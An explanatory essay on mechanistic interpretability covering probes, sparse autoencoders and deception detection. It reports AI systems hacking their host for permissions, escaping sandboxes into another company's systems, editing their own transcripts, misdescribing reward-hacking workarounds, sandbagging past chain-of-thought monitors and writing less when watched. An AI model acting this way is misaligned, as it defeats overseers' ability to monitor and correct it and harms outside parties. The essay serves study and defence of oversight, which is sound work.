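# Mechanistic interpretability as a standard practice in AI development: what it can show and what remains out of reach

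## What mechanistic interpretability is and where it could enter model development

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by studying what happens inside the network as it processes an input. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Developers can look up every one of those numbers and still not know how the network works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

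### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often dozens.

The model starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model is thousands of entries long. At every layer, two components read this vector and add something to it. The attention component brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward component then transforms what has accumulated at a single position. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

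*x* + *A* + *M*

where *A* is the output of attention and *M* is the output of the feed-forward component, which takes *x* + *A* as its input. Since each component adds to the vector and does not replace it, a late layer can use what a much earlier one wrote. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities.

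The weights are the numbers that determine what each component does with its input. They change during training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing a particular input, so they differ for every text. Researchers who speak of reading a model's internals usually mean its activations.

A single entry in one of these lists rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors in the space of possible activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a toy network of three numbers. If the activations over many texts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". Researchers can score a new activation by scaling the arrow to length 1, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding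 up the products. An activation of (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) then scores 0.94, and one of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.09. With thousands of entries instead of three, there is room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap, and one activation can point partly along many of them at once.

### Outside, inside, and the gap between correlation and mechanism

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights. Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is a black-box method because that reasoning is part of the model's output. Lindsey (2026) classifies it the same way in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The chain of thought is not guaranteed to mention everything that shaped the answer.

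Access to activations isn't an explanation either. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations, can find a direction that correlates with deception but plays no part in producing it. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the problems with probing, which detects correlations rather than causal variables.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, shows how misleading a correlation can be. The model sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. During these episodes, Anthropic found activity in features for security risks and unsafe code. (A feature is an item in a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned, and researchers label it with the concept that seems to activate it.) When Anthropic suppressed these features, according to Astral Codex Ten,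 the model became more aggressive. Apparently the features were helping the model recognise that an action was risky and hold back, rather than driving the bad behaviour as the correlation suggested. A mechanistic explanation has to identify what a part contributes, so that researchers can predict what will change when they alter it.

Expectations of the field have changed considerably in a few years. Researchers first hoped to match single neurons to single concepts, but this mostly failed. In 2023 they had early success with combinations of neurons, which fit the superposition hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were producing different maps of the same model, features were vaguer than their labels, and the maps generally did no better than simpler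 methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. Lindsey described a comparable change of priorities at Anthropic a year later.

### Four kinds of claim

When a developer reports that it "found" something in a model's activations, the word can cover claims of very different strength.

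The weakest is a hypothesis about a behaviour, where some internal signal suggests why the model acted as it did and gives an investigator something to test. The features in Mythos Preview supported a hypothesis of this kind, and its most natural version was wrong. Hypotheses can still point an investigator to the right transcript out of thousands, but a plausible story about activations is easy to produce, and it comes with no error rate.

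A detector with measured error rates is stronger. Researchers have tested it on cases whose true status they know, so they can state what share of the bad cases it catches and what share of the harmless ones it wrongly flags. Both rates matter because serious misbehaviour is rare. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad, a detector that catches 99% of bad interactions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will catch 99 of the 100 bad ones in a million interactions and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The measured rates also hold only for data that resemble the test cases.

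A causal explanation identifies the parts of the network that produce a behaviour and shows that changing them changes the behaviour as predicted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contain a small example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. They found that features that respond to harm interacted with refusal features to turn attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is good evidence about the mechanism in this setting, but it covers one model and one question format, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. It does not establish whether the same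 mechanism operates when a model withholds information in a long conversation.

The strongest claim is verification, which means establishing with known confidence that a model will not behave in a specified bad way on any relevant input. This is hard to support with tests alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers testing and safeguards for a model released that September, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In principle, internal evidence could do better by showing that the network contains nothing capable of producing the behaviour. But researchers would have to account for everything in the network that could matter, including the parts they have not managed to interpret.

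These claims are ordered from weakest to strongest, but a method can support a stronger claim without supporting every weaker one. A detector can work well even if nobody knows why, and a correct explanation of 129 multiple-choice answers may not help detect problems. The later sections assess each method by which of these claims it supports.

### Where internal evidence could enter

Development begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this point, it is unclear what the network has learned. For example, if developers removed material on weapons from the training text and the model can't answer questions about weapons, it may lack the knowledge or the questions may have failed to bring it out, and each case calls for different precautions.

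Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the replies they want. Two models can give the same replies to those examples even if one has learned a general disposition and the other a habit limited to similar conversations. Behavioural tests can distinguish the two only in situations that somebody thought to test. Internal evidence could indicate whether a model uses the same computation in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

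In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers need to know whether the model has learned to do the task or to satisfy the grader. The model's own account may not settle this. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularization of the code, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this wording as proof of deliberate concealment. A reliable reading of the activations could help show whether the model represented the workaround as a violation.

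Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for assessment before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI and found that at the highest reasoning effort the model expressed this awareness in 50.6% of samples. Given those rates and a testing period of three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The 50.6% includes only samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested. Evidence from inside the model could show how often it recognises a test without writing so, and whether its good behaviour depends on that recognition.

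After release, the question narrows to whether something is going wrong in the current conversation. Checking is useful only if it takes little compute and gives a result in time to act. Some developers already use internal signals for this. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with classifiers that read activations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

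Investigators could also use mechanistic interpretability to find out why something went wrong. In July 2026 AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the published reports, that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had looked into ways of editing their own transcripts. METR found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic",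 and Henry found the same for OpenAI's own report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. OpenAI may have done interpretability work that it did not publish, but the public account of the incident relies on text that the agents wrote and had tried to change.

### Why written reasoning has become a weaker guide

Developers rely on the chain of thought because it is in plain language and has worked. In OpenAI's evaluations, a monitor (a second model that checks the first) does substantially better with access to the reasoning than with access to the actions alone. But the newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and what they do write gives a monitor less information.

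Anthropic reported one such change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2. Lindsey calls it "much more capable" than previous Claude models at solving problems without verbalizing its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model competition mathematics problems with no room for written reasoning and estimated the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that the model solves half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training, but contamination would have to inflate the figure more than eightfold to account for the whole gap.

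Astra's chain of thought is also less informative when it exists. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what the model had done, using only the task and the reasoning, and Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from short or nearly empty chains of thought that left out what the monitor needed. The gap narrowed with longer reasoning but persisted in some tests on health questions and destructive actions. In those tests, the experimenters had shifted the model's answers by changing its inputs, and the model gave a seemingly independent justification that did not reveal the influence.

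OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to follow arbitrary rules, such as avoiding certain words, while solving a problem. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the right answer.

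This matters most for sandbagging, deliberate underperformance in a test, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like a mistake. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to evade detection. A sandbagging monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

These results mostly show what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But in one experiment, researchers told the model to attack a decoy system, and when they added that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less, even though they hadn't asked it to hide anything. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. OpenAI also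 found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When it secretly solved mathematics problems that required written reasoning, a monitor with the full record always detected this. Written reasoning therefore remains informative for tasks that are too hard to do without it, though the 30.9-minute estimate suggests that this set of tasks is shrinking.

OpenAI names activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, and Lindsey cites the decline as a reason to improve and deploy white-box monitoring sooner. Computation that a network doesn't write down still passes through its activations, so there is information to read there, but reading it is hard. As Henry notes, Smith and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of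 thought.

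## Probes: classifiers that read a model's activations

The simplest way to read a model's activations is to choose a property in advance and check for it. A probe takes in activations and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely it is that the property is present. The property can be anything for which researchers can collect labelled examples, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, whether the model is lying, or whether it recognises that it is being tested.

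### From labelled examples to a score

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects requests, labels each one 1 (attack) or 0 (harmless), runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. If *h* is an activation, a linear probe calculates

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a single number that shifts every score up or down. The product *w* · *h* works like the score in the "cat direction" example. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1.

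Training the probe is ordinary logistic regression, and it changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. Each example has a penalty of −ln(*p*) if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if its label is 0, and training looks for the *w* and *b* that give the smallest total penalty.

If activations had only three numbers, training might produce *w* = (4, −2, 0) and *b* = −1. The zero means the third number didn't help tell attacks from harmless requests. A new request with the activation (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) gives 3.6 − 0.4 + 0 − 1 = 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.90. A request with (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) gives −1, which becomes 0.27.

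The developer still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a request. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first request, 0.95 flags neither and 0.2 flags both. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

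Real requests also have many tokens, each with its own activation, so the developer needs a rule for pooling the scores. Averaging them all can hide an attack in a long text. Suppose 990 tokens of harmless code score −1 each before the sigmoid, followed by a ten-token request for an attack that scores 2.2 per token. The average is −0.97, which the sigmoid converts to only 0.28. Keeping only the highest token score would catch the attack at 0.90, but a single outlier of 3 in a harmless text would also raise an alarm. A compromise is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average. The attack still scores 2.2, while the outlier and nine ordinary tokens at −1 average −0.6.

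### Why probes are cheap

A probe adds little computation because the model already computes its activations to reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 operations per token. It estimates about 8 billion operations for running the same token through a separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Other internal methods are more complex than a probe because a sparse autoencoder is a second network with a large dictionary, and an activation verbalizer is a whole language model.

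Only those who run the model and can access its activations benefit from this saving. A probe trained on one model also generally won't work on another, because the second model will represent the same property along a different direction. Developers therefore have to retrain and retest their probes when they release a new model.

### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included harmless questions that resemble attack requests, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Without such examples, a probe could score well by detecting the topic of security rather than an intention to attack.

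Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones with a harmful request hidden before, after or between large bodies of code. For comparison, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts. The table gives some of the error rates they report.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
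|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe performed passably on short attacks but missed almost every long one, which is the averaging problem from the toy example at full scale. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this did not solve the problem when the probe was trained only on short prompts. The MultiMax probe, which keeps the highest-scoring tokens, caught nearly all the long attacks but falsely flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers selected the rolling-window probe for further work. It takes weighted averages over runs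 of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, cutting the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%. But training became 22 times as expensive because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens no longer fit in the training hardware's memory.

Probes can work on kinds of text they were not trained on. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations that could lead to significant harm, and the probes also worked well on varied real-world data. Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. When DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce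 the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on this work. The error rates above come from test sets, not live use. But because they were measured on cases with known labels, these probes meet the standard for a detector on the kinds of prompt the researchers tested.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic uses a probe to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier safeguard used separate language models to read inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that earlier system required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

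In the newer design, a linear probe reads activations from all layers as the model writes. If a running average of the probe's scores crosses a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score weights the probe's output at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Scoring unfinished replies complicates training, because each label covers a whole conversation and a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. If every token had equal weight, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly predicted harm. This reduces the influence of innocent openings in harmful conversations and heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless ones.

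In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a safeguard scores live traffic without controlling it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to compute. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no single strategy that worked on all eight target questions. This is stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, because the attackers could change their approach when an attempt failed.

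Anthropic extended the method to cybersecurity when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, adding six new probes, according to Cyber Security News. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that blocking traffic in real time "will create friction for legitimate research", since defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

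### When bad requests are rare

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests and only 100 are bad, a tenth of the share in the earlier example. A probe that catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 95 bad requests and 99,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all.

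A second classifier with the same error rates could check only the flagged requests. It would keep about 90 of the 95 bad ones and wrongly confirm about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so roughly one in twelve of the remaining flags would be real. The reviewer would need about 36 hours to check them. Since the second classifier runs on only 1% of traffic, the developer can use a much more expensive one. In DeepMind's tests, a probe that passed its uncertain cases to Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

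The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Harmless requests that set off the probe are likely to look like attacks, which makes them hard for any classifier. In DeepMind's tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of the harmless security questions. If all the probe's false alarms were as difficult as those questions, the second stage would confirm about 14,000 of them, and fewer than 1 in 150 of the remaining flags would be real.

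A probe and a language model seem to make partly different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This makes the probe more useful in a combined system than you would expect from its error rate alone.

A second stage cannot catch bad requests that the first stage missed, so developers set the first threshold low. If the probe flagged 5.5% of the 10 million requests, including 99 of the bad ones, the second classifier would have 550,000 requests to check. At the same error rates as before, it would correctly flag 94 bad requests and wrongly flag about 5,500 harmless ones. The lower threshold would therefore catch four more bad requests and add about 4,500 false alarms.

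Whether that is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals, and if only 100 requests were harmful, at least 4,900 of those refusals would be mistakes. A company can accept this when a mistake only leaves a harmless question unanswered, but the same flags would be poor grounds for banning a user or concluding that a model had lied.

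### Probes for deception

People can usually read a request and agree on whether it asks for an attack. But to label an answer as deceptive, they need to know what the model believed and perhaps what it was trying to achieve.

Early results were nevertheless encouraging. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Anthropic built the probes from generic contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

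In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used a probe to look for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The Apollo researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then fed it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, so the probe had to pick up the effect of the instruction. They also left out the last five tokens, which kept the probe from relying on whether the statement was true.

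After this simple training, the probe also detected deception in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test, with AUROCs above 0.96. The team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe for their paper *Did you lie?*. They could reproduce the 96% figure on a set of role-playing scenarios only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens even though the probe classifies a reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. Getting a usable error rate seems to depend on the threshold as much as on the direction the probe found.

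Other researchers' probes did worse on role-play. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, describes several similar probes, three of which reached a perfect AUROC on data like their training set. On role-playing scenarios, the best scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's probe on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests two explanations. The larger model may represent truth more clearly, or the probes may have done worse because the deception in the role-plays was in the content of the answers, while in the training data it came only from the instruction.

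It is also debatable whether role-play should count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a liar may be following instructions without intending to mislead anyone.

### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe can separate its training examples by any difference between them, including one that nobody intended. Natarajan and colleagues describe an earlier truth probe that failed on negated versions of the statements in its training data. Similarly, deception probes often flag innocent storytelling, which suggests that they partly detect the difference between recalling facts and making things up.

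In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may be reacting to a departure from what the role calls for. They also tested the standard probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using questions from the MASK benchmark that pressure a model to contradict facts it has learned. The AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

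Detecting deception is also difficult because it may not have a single internal form. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts accounted for only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and outright lying.

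Averaged over ten test sets, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.689 and the best single replacement had 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, but this helps only with kinds of deception that somebody has thought of.

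### Lies that come from training

The experiments so far mostly involve models given an instruction or scenario that encouraged them to lie. Developers worry more about a model that acquires a reason to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two situations.

For the first, they prompted 31 models to lie about facts the models knew. Apollo's type of probe generally did better on more capable models, a hopeful sign that honesty becomes easier to detect as models improve. For the second, they built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. One acted on the belief that the user was a woman, choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

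They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning.

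Apollo's type of probe was also near chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same false denials about gender, so training was not the only cause of the decline. The "did you lie?" probe performed well on the prompted denials, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

Apollo's type of probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it scored lies above honest answers more often than not, even though the threshold no longer separated them. An investigator could use such scores to choose which answers to examine first, but could not give a reliable error rate for a model whose lies arose in some other way. Nobody had trained these models to evade the probes, and optimising a model against a probe's score can encourage evasion.

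## Sparse autoencoders, neurons and the search for the right unit of analysis

A probe can find only properties that researchers chose to look for. To learn what else a network represents, they have to break its activations into parts without knowing beforehand what those parts will be. This helps only if each part means something by itself, and researchers still disagree about which parts do.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

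The neuron is the obvious candidate for the unit of analysis. In a transformer, neurons are in the feed-forward component of each layer. Each neuron calculates one number from its input vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

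Researchers often could not find a single role for a neuron. In the most famous case, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated roles. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

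Superposition became the leading explanation. A network with two numbers to store three concepts can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), which scores 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the other two. Treating negative scores as zero gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each scores 0.5 instead of 1.

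So the scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most text. With thousands of numbers, a network could fit in far more directions with much less overlap. But single neurons become hard to interpret. In the example, all three concepts change the first number, so anyone studying that number alone would see it respond to unrelated things. If real networks work like this, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study anything else.

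### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to do this, usually on the activations from one layer. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths:

*f* = ReLU(*E* · *h* + *b*)

*E* and *b* are a learned table of weights and a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list *f* is much longer than *h*. For example, Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers. On any one token, nearly all the strengths in *f* are zero, which is why the code is called "sparse".

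The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each feature has a direction, and the reconstruction *r* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

|*h* − *r*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the strengths, and researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. They also fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

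For example, the activation for the word "lion" might be (0.9, 1.2). A dictionary with one feature for words beginning with L, in the direction (1, 0), and another for big cats, in the direction (0, 1), can rebuild it exactly at strengths of 0.9 and 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.21. A single "lion" feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, at a strength of 1.5, and its penalty is only 0.15, so training favours it. Training will also lower the strength slightly, to 1.45, because this reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in error. To avoid this bias towards low strengths, some newer designs penalise the number of active features or allow only a fixed number of them.

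The SAE identifies its features only by number, so researchers have another language model label them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual procedure in 2025. The labelling model is given texts that activate the feature strongly, less strongly or not at all, and writes an explanation. It then uses this explanation to estimate how strongly the feature responds to new texts, and the correlation between these estimates and the true values is the feature's score.

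A high average score can be misleading. A dictionary could contain thousands of features that each respond to one rare pair of words, and a few unintelligible features that produce almost all of the reconstruction. Most features would then have excellent labels, but the labels would explain very little about any given activation. The DeepMind team therefore recommends also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

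### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

The "lion" example also shows a common fault called absorption. Once the dictionary has a "lion" feature, the feature for words beginning with L doesn't activate on "lion", even though the word fits its label. This makes features risky to use as detectors, because the exceptions don't appear in the label. In a related fault, called splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as algebra and geometry in place of mathematics. The concepts researchers find therefore depend partly on the dictionary size they choose.

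SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's activations. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and check how much worse the model's predictions become. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features, the predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. If a dictionary listed the network's own concepts, you would expect different runs to produce much the same list.

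Tests on random networks are more worrying. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any concepts a method finds in it must come from somewhere else. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of such networks. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-imaging methods found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. This can happen with SAEs partly because even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find structure that was already in the text.

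SAEs may still find more than this. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs trained on the finished version of Pythia-1B, a small language model, with SAEs trained on a random version of it. On most tests that used labelled data, the SAEs from the finished model did significantly better. They did worse on one test of whether removing selected features disrupts the intended classifier, but this comparison may be misleading because classifiers on the random model were much less accurate to begin with.

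*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a control that keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. If such an SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score can't be evidence that training found the right directions.

### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

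Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so the DeepMind team tested whether SAEs were useful. The team trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the 4,046 training examples had a jailbreak attached, and others contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the request's words. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

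SAEs were supposed to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalised best, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

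The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had discarded information that was useful mainly for the unfamiliar prompts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Probes built from SAE features performed best only rarely, mainly when many training labels were wrong. After these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as one of their tools.

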